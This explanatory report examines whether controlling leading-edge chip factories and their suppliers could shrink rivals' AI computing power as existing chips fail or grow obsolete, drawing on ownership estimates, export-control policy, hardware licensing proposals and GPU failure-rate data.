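# Can control of chip factories reverse the spread of AI computing power as existing chips wear out?

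## Why chip factories and ageing chips matter to the spread of AI

AI systems run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running these systems. The best known are the data-center chips of Nvidia, an American company. Google designs its own, the TPU, and in China Huawei makes the Ascend. Researchers call the computing power of these chips "compute". Companies and governments in many countries own some of it, a spread known as compute diffusion. But nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories capable of leading-edge fabrication, which means making chips with the densest generations of transistors in volume production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, leads that business and relies on a handful of firms for its machines and for the memory that sits beside each processor.

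A chip maker has little control over a chip after selling it, and the buyer may resell it, move it abroad or hide it. But chips fail, and those that keep working fall behind newer ones, so an owner who wants to keep up must return to the same few factories. Suppose that some state, company or coalition, which we will call the controller, could decide who receives new leading-edge chips and the tools to make them. We will call anyone whose supply it tries to cut off a rival. In the strongest form of this argument, the controller could reduce its rivals' compute by cutting off replacements and waiting, without having to find their chips and seize or destroy them, perhaps at the risk of war. Hidden chips age just as registered ones do, so a government that turned away every inspector would still lose its hardware. The controller would only have to guard a few factories and toolmakers, which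 are large, well known and hard to copy, and it could keep buying chips for itself.

The argument matters because of a worry known as lock-in: that one actor could gain a lead in AI and make it permanent. Widely held compute seems to guard against this, because many others can then train their own systems, compete with the leader and refuse its terms. If the spread of compute can be undone just by waiting for chips to wear out, this protection is temporary, and it matters greatly whether it lasts two years or twenty. A government that lets chips spread today will be unable to reverse that decision later if nothing can undo the spread.

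### Two kinds of reversal

An owner's stock is the compute it has working now. Its inflow is what it adds in a year from any source, whether by purchase, by smuggling or from a factory of its own. The attrition rate is the share of the stock that permanently stops working in a year. Take a rival with 1,000 identical chips, of which 50 fail in the first year, and let the controller stop all deliveries. After a year 950 chips still work. If 5% of the survivors go on failing each year, about 900 remain after two years and about 600 after ten, and the stock takes thirteen and a half years to halve. (The 5% is there to make the sums easy, and real chips need not fail at a steady rate.) In general:

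stock next year = (1 − attrition rate) × stock this year + inflow

The stock shrinks only while the inflow is smaller than the losses, which makes the scheme sensitive to leaks. If a rival loses 50 chips a year and obtains 50 replacements, its stock does not shrink. It may need far fewer than 50 to maintain its computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters, found that performance per chip grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that pace, a chip made three years from now would do the work of about four current ones, and about a dozen smuggled chips would replace 50 dead ones.

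A chip can also become obsolete, meaning that it still works but is no longer worth running, or no longer competitive, beside newer ones. Obsolescence therefore depends on what chips other people own. An owner who cannot replace an obsolete chip may well keep running it, so the age at which a wealthy cloud company discards its hardware is a poor guide to what a rival that cannot get new chips would do.

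"Reverse" can therefore mean two things. In an absolute reversal, rivals end up with less working compute than they had when the cut-off began. In a relative reversal, they keep their compute, but it shrinks as a share of the controller's. Suppose the controller in the example also starts with 1,000 chips and its stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, close to the recent growth rate of the world's stock. After two years it has the equivalent of 6,250 of the old chips, and the rival's roughly 900 chips equal 14% of that. If none of the rival's chips had failed, the share would be 16%. Wear accounts for two percentage points of the fall from 100% to 14%, and the controller's growth accounts for the rest.

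The two reversals run on very different timetables. A relative reversal is clear within a year or two if the controller keeps growing fast, whereas an absolute one, at the rate in the example, would take more than a decade to remove even half of the stock. Leakage also affects them differently. Deliveries worth 5% of the rival's stock a year are enough to prevent an absolute reversal entirely. A relative reversal hardly requires a cut-off, because the ratio of the rival's stock to the controller's still falls by a fifth each year if the rival's doubles and the controller's grows 2.5-fold. But a relative reversal depends on the controller's growth. If that growth stalls for lack of electricity, money or customers, the rival's share falls only slowly, as its chips fail.

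### Who holds AI compute now

The best public estimates of how AI compute is distributed come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from customs records, company accounts and industry analysts' reports. In an October 2026 entry in its *Geopolitics of AI*, the group estimated that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also counted compute by owner and found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures measure different things, because American companies also build data centers abroad and many other firms own chips in the United States.

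Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, so that different chips can be added together. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, so the total was roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Outside the five big companies, Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, of which CoreWeave is the largest, firms that buy chips for their own use, and "sovereign AI" projects. The last are investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. They made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states seem to own most of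 the chips.

AI computing power is thus less widely spread than the phrase "compute diffusion" suggests, and much of the spread is within the United States. The effect of controlling chip supply therefore depends on who controls it. If the American government cut off the rest of the world, it would be acting against owners who have received about 28% of the compute supplied since 2022, according to Epoch AI's count by location. This would not affect competition among Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the others unless the government also decided which of them could buy chips. A single American company with the same power over supply would have most of its rivals in its own country.

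The AI compute that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of that year had been added during the year. Whoever controlled the factories would therefore be much better placed relying on the growth in new compute than on old chips wearing out, because most of the hardware would be nearly new at the start and, at the present rate, a single year's additions exceed all the compute that existed before.

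The spread of AI computing power may already be reversing in relative terms, even without a general cut-off of chips. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, puts the American share of world compute above 70% and still rising. The yearly figures are available only second-hand, from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's results. It reports that the United States took 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If those numbers are right, the rest of the world's share of new compute fell from 28% in 2025 to 22% in the first half of 2026. But because total additions were growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rest of the world would still have been adding compute about twice as fast as before.

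A cut-off could widen the gap in computing power by increasing the controller's supply as well as reducing its rivals'. IFP, a think tank in Washington, looks at exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that the company has made for Chinese buyers. It argues that as long as chip production cannot expand quickly, the United States loses more compute than China gains from every H200 exported, because the H200 takes up factory capacity that newer and faster chips also need. On this view, a controller that refuses to sell to its rivals loses little and gets the better chips itself. The argument holds only while domestic demand exceeds supply. In a glut, the factories would lose sales if the controller refused to sell to rivals.

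For this question, the most important caution about the ownership figures is that Epoch AI builds them from sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the headline numbers rest mainly on the revenue that chip vendors report when they deliver hardware to their immediate customers, who may be server assemblers. Unsold inventory is not counted, and weeks or months can pass before the delivered chips run in a data center. Because the total is cumulative, it equals the working stock only if few chips have failed or been retired, an assumption that ageing puts in doubt. Two thirds of the total is less than a year old, so the error is probably small for the world as a whole, but it would be larger for an owner that stopped buying chips some years ago.

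The owner of a chip is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts it as belonging to those companies. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. Rated speed, too, is a rough measure of what a chip can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares rated compute with an index that also reflects memory and the links between chips. The world's rated compute grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times. In running agents, a rival limited to old chips would therefore fall behind faster than a count in H100-equivalents suggests.

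China's share is especially uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted compute by owner and gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total, half the later figure, which counted by location. The April count left out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. Set beside the small example, these numbers make an absolute reversal look difficult. Five percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is about a million. If a twentieth of those failed each year, China would have to replace 50,000, and even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips would cover almost six years of such losses.

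### Supply control in the literature

The supply side of the argument predates these data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) named four properties of compute that might lead governments to govern AI through its hardware. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they take up space and draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object from a buyer, which is hard to do with data or algorithms. Compute is quantifiable, and a few actors dominate several steps of its supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits with light). Sastry and colleagues wrote that policymakers might use these properties for purposes such as changing the pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development across countries. The risks they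 listed included the centralization of power and the incentive for those shut out to evade the controls or build their own supply chain.

Access to chips is easiest to restrict before they are sold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they one day want to. He judges that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips already sold and distributed, because so few facilities make them. A new way of making chips without giant factories would change this, but he thinks it unlikely in the near term because manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He is more pessimistic about chips already sold. He writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", although in his table of pathways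 he rates the inability to track existing hardware as only difficult to reverse.

Barnett's analysis of hardware depends on whether governments can locate chips, gather them into known data centers and monitor them there. Ageing is a possible reply to his pessimism, because even chips that nobody can find will eventually stop working. This reply is weaker the more slowly they fail. If an untracked stock takes thirteen years to halve, "effectively irreversible" is still a fair description for any government that has to act within five.

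He also wants supply control for a different purpose. In the regime he describes, states ban training runs above a certain size, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and let new chips go only to those centers. They inspect one another so that each can be confident its rivals are complying too. But a single controller could restrict everybody else with the same central instrument, deciding at the factory who gets new chips. The difference is whether the party that controls the supply also accepts the limits, which control of the factories does not determine.

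Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the bottom of that range, the 900 chips that survive two years of cut-off in the small example could do what would have taken about 8,000 at the start, provided that their owner learns of the new methods or invents them. Losing 5% of chips a year to wear would not offset that gain. Barnett also notes that although training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. A rival with a shrinking stock may therefore become unable to train the best systems but still be able to run very capable ones. Barnett's regime addresses this problem by restricting research, and the participating states would have to accept and verify the restrictions. A controller acting alone could cut unwilling rivals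 off from the factories, but it would have no comparable control over what their researchers discover.

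## Which supplies would have to be cut off

How much a controller would have to cut off depends on whether its rival buys AI chips or makes them. Most owners of AI compute buy finished chips, so stopping deliveries would end their legal supply. But a rival that could no longer buy from Nvidia might design its own chips and order them from TSMC, as Google does, unless the controller also decided whose orders TSMC accepts. A rival with its own chip factories, such as China, would keep producing until it ran short of memory chips or chipmaking machines. The controller can withhold those too, but the further back in the supply chain it cuts, the longer the rival can keep making chips.

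### From the lithography machine to the server

An AI chip begins as a set of design files. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer of the circuit, a lithography machine prints a pattern on the wafer with light, and other machines etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML also sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older kind that prints coarser patterns. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the other equipment.

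Cutting off machines takes the longest to affect a rival, because its existing fabs keep running. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and its best DUV machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, still makes AI processors for Huawei with the DUV machines it has. The process is slow, and industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, against the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. One analyst thinks SMIC cannot shrink its transistors further with these machines. Seven years without EUV machines have made China's AI chips more expensive and less advanced but have not ended production. Production would end only if the DUV machines broke down and nobody could repair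 them.

TSMC took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce. Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. These shares cover every generation of chip. TSMC's share is even larger for the most advanced chips, including the processors it makes for the main American designers. If TSMC refused a rival's orders, the rival would still receive the chips already in production, since a wafer takes some months to pass through a fab. Samsung would also have to refuse the rival, because it takes orders for advanced chips too.

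The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, joined by tiny vertical connections. The stack sits beside the processor and passes data to it through many more channels than ordinary memory has. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time, waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). 김 (2026) reported in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* that Micron, the only American company of the three, had a market share in the mid-teens in June 2026. That leaves roughly four fifths of the supply with the two South Korean firms, so the United States could not cut off HBM by giving orders to Micron alone.

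A ban on HBM starts to limit a rival's chip production only once the rival has used up its stockpile. The United States announced such a ban against China in December 2024, and by the time it took effect Chinese companies had bought enough HBM to make about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to an estimate in an AI Frontiers article. A ban on the machines that make HBM takes longer to limit production. An analysis cited in the same article found that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had probably acquired enough equipment to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027.

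The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. The leading AI chips all depend on TSMC's method, CoWoS, which sets the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A company that had obtained both processors and HBM would still need TSMC, or a copy of its process, to turn them into AI chips. Because packaging comes near the end of production, refusing to package chips would reduce deliveries sooner than refusing to make wafers.

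Server makers finally mount the chips on boards with power supplies, cooling and network links. Assembly is a poor place for a cut-off because many companies, including Chinese ones, can do it. The US Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese firms as buyers of Nvidia's H200 or as assemblers of servers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By May 2026 the department had cleared the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. A stop on finished products thus works fast. It ended the inflow at once for buyers who had counted on those chips, although the chips they already owned kept working.

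### The scarcest input

The scarcest of these inputs has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Packaging was the scarcest at first, and around the end of 2024 the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded capacity, and the four designers' share fell to between 80% and 85%. Memory became the bottleneck. In the second half of 2025 the four used nearly all the world's HBM, partly because new chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. HBM rose from about half of the four designers' component costs to about two thirds in two years. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

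Leading-edge processor wafers were easier to get than HBM or CoWoS. The four designers used only about 11% of these wafers, because phones, personal computers and network equipment need them too, and a chip designer who wanted more could outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS have hardly any buyers outside AI, so the supply for AI grows only when someone builds new capacity. The 11% figure covers 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts only TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer generations. Demand has grown since then. TSMC's lines for both generations were running at full capacity by the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer process.

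IFP's case against H200 exports implies that a controller loses little by cutting off a buyer when supply is scarce. American policy already reflects this, since exporters of H200 chips to China must show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. But the controller would keep its power without a shortage. If SK Hynix and its competitors built enough new lines to end the HBM shortage, the same three firms would still decide who gets HBM. Those lines also depend on ASML's EUV machines, which customers have reportedly offered to pay for as part of SK Hynix's expansion. ASML could therefore slow the growth of both processor and memory production, though only over years.

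### How one state reaches factories in another

No country has all the steps within its borders. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, most HBM makers are South Korean, and American and Japanese firms supply other essential machines. The United States claims authority over much of this chain through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, part of its export-control law. Export controls normally apply to goods that leave a country's own territory, but this rule also lets the Commerce Department require a licence for goods that one foreign company makes abroad with American software or technology and sells to another.

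The December 2024 version goes further for chipmaking equipment. According to AI Frontiers, it covers any machine that contains a chip made with American technology. If a foreign toolmaker designs an etching machine without American help and builds it in its own country, it may still need Washington's permission to sell the machine to a Chinese fab if the control unit contains one such chip. Nearly every modern machine contains one, so the rule covers practically the whole supply chain outside China.

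But the rule has large exemptions for companies headquartered in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose export controls resemble the American ones. The United States therefore relies on Dutch and Japanese rules and on informal agreements to restrict lithography exports, and these still allow sales of some older DUV machines to China. The United States could withdraw an exemption on its own, and AI Frontiers suggests withdrawing Japan's as a last resort. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies a deadline to adopt matching controls and apply the rule if they missed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

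On paper, the rule comes close to making the United States a controller by itself. In practice, its force depends on what a foreign firm would lose by ignoring it. The Commerce Department can put such a firm on its Entity List, which bars American companies from doing business with it unless they get a special licence, and these are hard to get. A fab that depends on American machines could hardly survive that. But the government of a country that is home to a key supplier could order the supplier to disobey the rule. The United States would then have to either give way or damage a company that its own chip designers need.

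Taiwan could stop TSMC's exports without such a rule, and the Netherlands could do the same with ASML's. A Taiwanese cutoff would have an effect much sooner, because TSMC's customers need new chips every quarter, whereas a fab can work for years with the machines it has.

### Dependence after the sale

A ban on new chips would achieve little if the manufacturer kept replacing broken ones under warranty, because the rival's stock would not shrink. The controller would have to end warranty replacements and the sale of spare boards on the same day it ended ordinary sales.

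Refusing spare parts might also make the stock of usable chips shrink a little faster than the chips themselves fail, because one faulty board or power supply can idle several good chips in the same server until it is repaired. The effect is likely to be modest, since owners would strip some servers to repair others, and many companies make fans, cables and power supplies.

Chips also depend on their maker for firmware, the code that runs inside the device, and for drivers, the programs that let a computer's operating system use it. New versions fix faults, close security holes and support new AI software. If Nvidia withheld them from a rival, the rival's chips would keep running on the versions they had, but its engineers would have to stop updating the rest of their software or write their own patches. This would make the chips obsolete sooner without making them fail sooner.

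A manufacturer could in principle build in a way to switch chips off remotely. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software shows where chips are and which driver versions they run but, according to Nvidia, cannot disable them or change how they behave, a choice meant to calm fears of a hidden kill switch. Those fears constrain any controller commercially, because a seller that could turn off foreign customers' data centers would give all of them a reason to look for another supplier.

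### Licences that expire

A licence that an owner must keep renewing would be far stronger than any of this, because it could give chips something close to an expiry date instead of leaving them to wear out slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposed designs. In one of them, the manufacturer scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each guarding an essential circuit. Each block holds a usage allowance, which falls with every computation. Once the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence. The issuer signs the licence with a secret digital key, and the block checks the signature against a matching public key fixed in the silicon at the factory. The block also generates a new random number for each renewal, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would need 400 million transistors,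 half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

A second design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case and routes all of the AI chip's instructions and data through it. One case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system, and nobody has published how much the routing slows the chip. The cheapest approach would adapt the performance counters already in an H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters and engineers designed them for finding faults, not for security.

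No working prototype exists for this kind of metering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried it. That makes five and a half to eight years in all, and chips sold before then would have no licence to withhold. The four years after development could be shortened if the stock of chips keeps growing quickly. If every new chip carried a licence from some date and the world's stock multiplied by 2.5 each year, chips without licences would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two, even if no old chip failed.

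For a controller, licences have a great advantage over an ordinary cut-off because they also work on smuggled chips, whose buyers still need renewals. But the rival must first acquire chips that need licences. A government that expected to become a target would buy as many chips that don't need licences as it could before the change, or pay more for a worse chip from somewhere else. The allowance in the first design counts computations rather than days, so an owner could save it for the most important work, and running the chip half as much would make the allowance last twice as long.

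The security standard matters even more. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards on nuclear material. This standard is reasonable for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it does not help against a rival that has already lost its supply and lets nobody in, since that rival has no reason to care what traces it leaves. Denying computing power to an unwilling state would require a lock that could withstand its best engineers for years.

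Manufacturers can already check where a chip is. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Jacobs describes, estimates a chip's location from its operating data and the time signals take to travel across the network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software was voluntary for most customers until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia gave no starting date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, the software can also confirm cryptographically that a component is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers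 more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is a small part of the world stock of many millions.

American law does not yet require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a light version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require manufacturers to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off, and it accepted some of their existing security practices. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody had diverted the chips illegally. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland, in *US Congress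 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Either would help a controller find diverted chips and punish the sellers, but the chips would keep running.

### Phones, consoles and graphics cards

The fabs that make AI chips also make processors for phones, laptops and game consoles. For every leading-edge wafer that the four AI chip designers used in 2024 and 2025, about eight went into other products. Smartphones still brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A boom in "high-performance computing", a category that includes AI, had raised that category's share to 68%. A controller that withheld all leading-edge chips from a country would stop that country's companies from making up-to-date phones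 and computers, and would deprive the controller's own suppliers of a large market.

Lawmakers therefore try to separate AI chips from other chips by performance. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 sets two performance thresholds (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). It would require an export licence for chips above the lower threshold and ban sales of chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, said Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if the matter were only "war games on Xbox". Sastry and colleagues likewise advise governments to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls.

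But a buyer can get around a threshold by combining many weaker chips that fall below it. Graphics cards are the obvious candidates, since AI chips descend from them. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia processors along smuggling routes into China and found the AD102 series alongside the A100 and H100. Nvidia uses the AD102 in a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and in professional models.

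Restricting HBM would separate AI chips from consumer products more cleanly. AMD first used HBM in a gaming chip in 2015, but almost all of it now goes into AI, so a ban on HBM and everything that contains it would hardly affect phones or consoles. The ban would have to cover products containing HBM as well as the memory itself. The American controls of December 2024 applied only to loose stacks, and several Taiwanese companies reportedly got around them by attaching Samsung's HBM to very simple processors, from which Chinese buyers could easily remove it. The ban would not cover graphics cards, which could still add to a rival's compute, though their slower memory makes them a poor substitute for data-center chips in work that moves a lot of data.

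A ban on DUV machines can't target AI chips alone. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics, and its fabs need DUV machines to make more of them. A full ban on DUV sales would tighten the supply of those chips everywhere, and of older memory chips too, when memory is already expensive. The controller could spare car and electronics makers by letting the sales continue, but SMIC has shown that machines of the same family can also produce AI chips.

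## How AI chips fail, and how many fail each year

If a rival's supply of new AI chips is cut off, its stock shrinks only as fast as its existing chips fail. AI chips have no moving parts and no fixed lifespan. They fail when heat, current, voltage or a factory flaw damages the chip or the board and connectors around it. Much of this damage builds up more slowly at lower temperatures, so owners have some control over how long their chips last.

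### What wears out

The finest wires inside a chip are only tens of nanometers wide, and the electrons flowing through them push metal atoms along. This is electromigration. Over the years gaps open in some places and metal piles up in others, until a wire breaks or touches the one beside it. In the 1960s James Black, an engineer at Motorola, worked out an equation for the average time this takes:

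mean time to failure = A × j^(−n) × e^(E / kT)

Here A is a constant that depends on the wire, j is the current per unit area of the wire's cross-section, and n is a number usually between 1 and 2. E is the energy an atom needs to break loose, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Because temperature is in the exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the wire's lifetime. With E at 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper, wires should last about 2.4 times as long at 70°C as at 80°C. With E at 0.7, common for older aluminum wires, they should still last nearly twice as long. But the equation covers only this one process, and a cooler chip may fail from another cause first.

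The insulation inside transistors also breaks down. It is a film a few nanometers thick between the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor, and the channel that carries the current. The voltage across the film slowly creates defects, and once enough of them form a path through it, current leaks. Heat makes this happen faster, and higher voltage makes it happen much faster. A chip has billions of transistors, and one that leaks may do no harm or may disable an essential circuit.

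Long before the insulation fails, electric charge gets trapped in and around it. The transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch on, and it switches more slowly. Chip makers allow for this by setting the clock speed below what a new chip could manage. When ageing has used up that margin, signals start to arrive late and the chip makes errors. Lowering the clock speed restores the margin, so this kind of ageing slows the chip before it makes it unusable.

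Solder joints fail from repeated heating and cooling. The chip, its package and the board expand by different amounts, which bends the joints between them until they crack. By a common rule of thumb, halving the temperature swing lets a joint survive about four times as many cycles, so steady work is easier on solder than jobs that start and stop. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, name thermal cycles as one cause of a fault in which a GPU "falls off the bus", meaning that its host computer loses contact with it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

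Memory faults can be temporary or permanent. A cosmic ray may flip a bit without causing damage, while a defective memory cell fails repeatedly. Error-correcting codes can correct a single wrong bit but can only detect a double-bit error. Since the A100, which preceded the H100, Nvidia's data-center chips have also been able to replace a faulty row of memory cells with a spare. A chip needs replacing if it runs out of spares. Cui and colleagues studied 848 GPUs of the A100's generation on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, over 855 days. Only six had double-bit errors, most of them during testing.

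Some damaged chips keep running but produce wrong results without warning. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of this silent corruption, AI training strains chips enough that it can expose defects factory tests miss. An owner short of chips might be tempted to keep using such a chip, but in a large training job its errors could spoil the work of thousands of other chips.

### The bathtub curve

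Engineers often draw the failure rate over a product's life as a curve shaped like a bathtub. It starts high, because some units leave the factory with flaws, then stays low for years and climbs again as the survivors wear out. A standard formula for the failure rate at age t is:

failure rate = (β / η) × (t / η)^(β − 1)

The constant η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. A full bathtub curve goes through all three cases in that order.

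The example of 1,000 chips that lose 5% a year assumes a constant failure rate, but wear-out would make the rate rise as chips age. If two stocks of chips both halve in eight years, one with a constant failure rate has 71% of its chips left after four years and 35% after twelve, while one with a β of 3 has 92% left after four years but only 10% after twelve. A low failure rate among young chips is therefore weak evidence that old chips will fail at a low rate.

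Failures in new hardware are well documented. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, notes that training on a new cluster made faulty GPUs more likely. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had solder problems on delivery and completed 92 to 93% of its test jobs, below the required 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. The manufacturer normally replaces such parts, but a rival that hurried to buy chips just before a cut-off would have to bear these early losses itself.

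### Where the figure of 9% a year comes from

The most quoted failure rate for AI chips comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. Training on this scale normally needs every chip at once, so a single fault can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta put 148 of them down to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, extended these figures to a full year:

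(148 + 72) × 365 / 54 ≈ 1,490 events a year

1,490 / 16,384 ≈ 9%

This is an attrition rate only if each of the 220 interruptions permanently disabled a different chip. Meta's paper does not report how many did. It counts the times the job stopped, so a GPU that recovers after a reset counts as much as one that never works again, and one bad GPU can be counted several times. Meta's automatic systems handled all but three interruptions without much human help, but they may have done so by moving the job to other servers, so this does not show whether the GPUs recovered.

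The rate could also be higher than 9%. Meta attributed another 48 interruptions to other parts of the GPU, such as its on-chip memory, and including them would raise the figure to 11%. The count also leaves out GPUs that broke while they were not working on the job. The paper gives the 148 faulty-GPU interruptions as 30.1% of 419, but they are 35%. The counts in the list add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake. If it were correct, there would have been 126 faulty-GPU interruptions and the rate would be 8%.

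A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a newer training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50, together 30% of the total. At the usual eight GPUs per server, Shilov's method gives a GPU failure rate of about 3% a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. Some of these involved GPUs, and counting all 122 would raise the rate to 5%.

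Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall from 9% to 3% to fixes for particular faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs, so it does not show that the chips had become sturdier. A GPU that Meta removed before it could stop the job may still have been dead. Interruptions can also far outnumber broken machines. In the same data, just seven servers caused 37 interruptions through silent corruption and other numerical errors. Such faults are hard to trace, though, so they probably recur more often than most.

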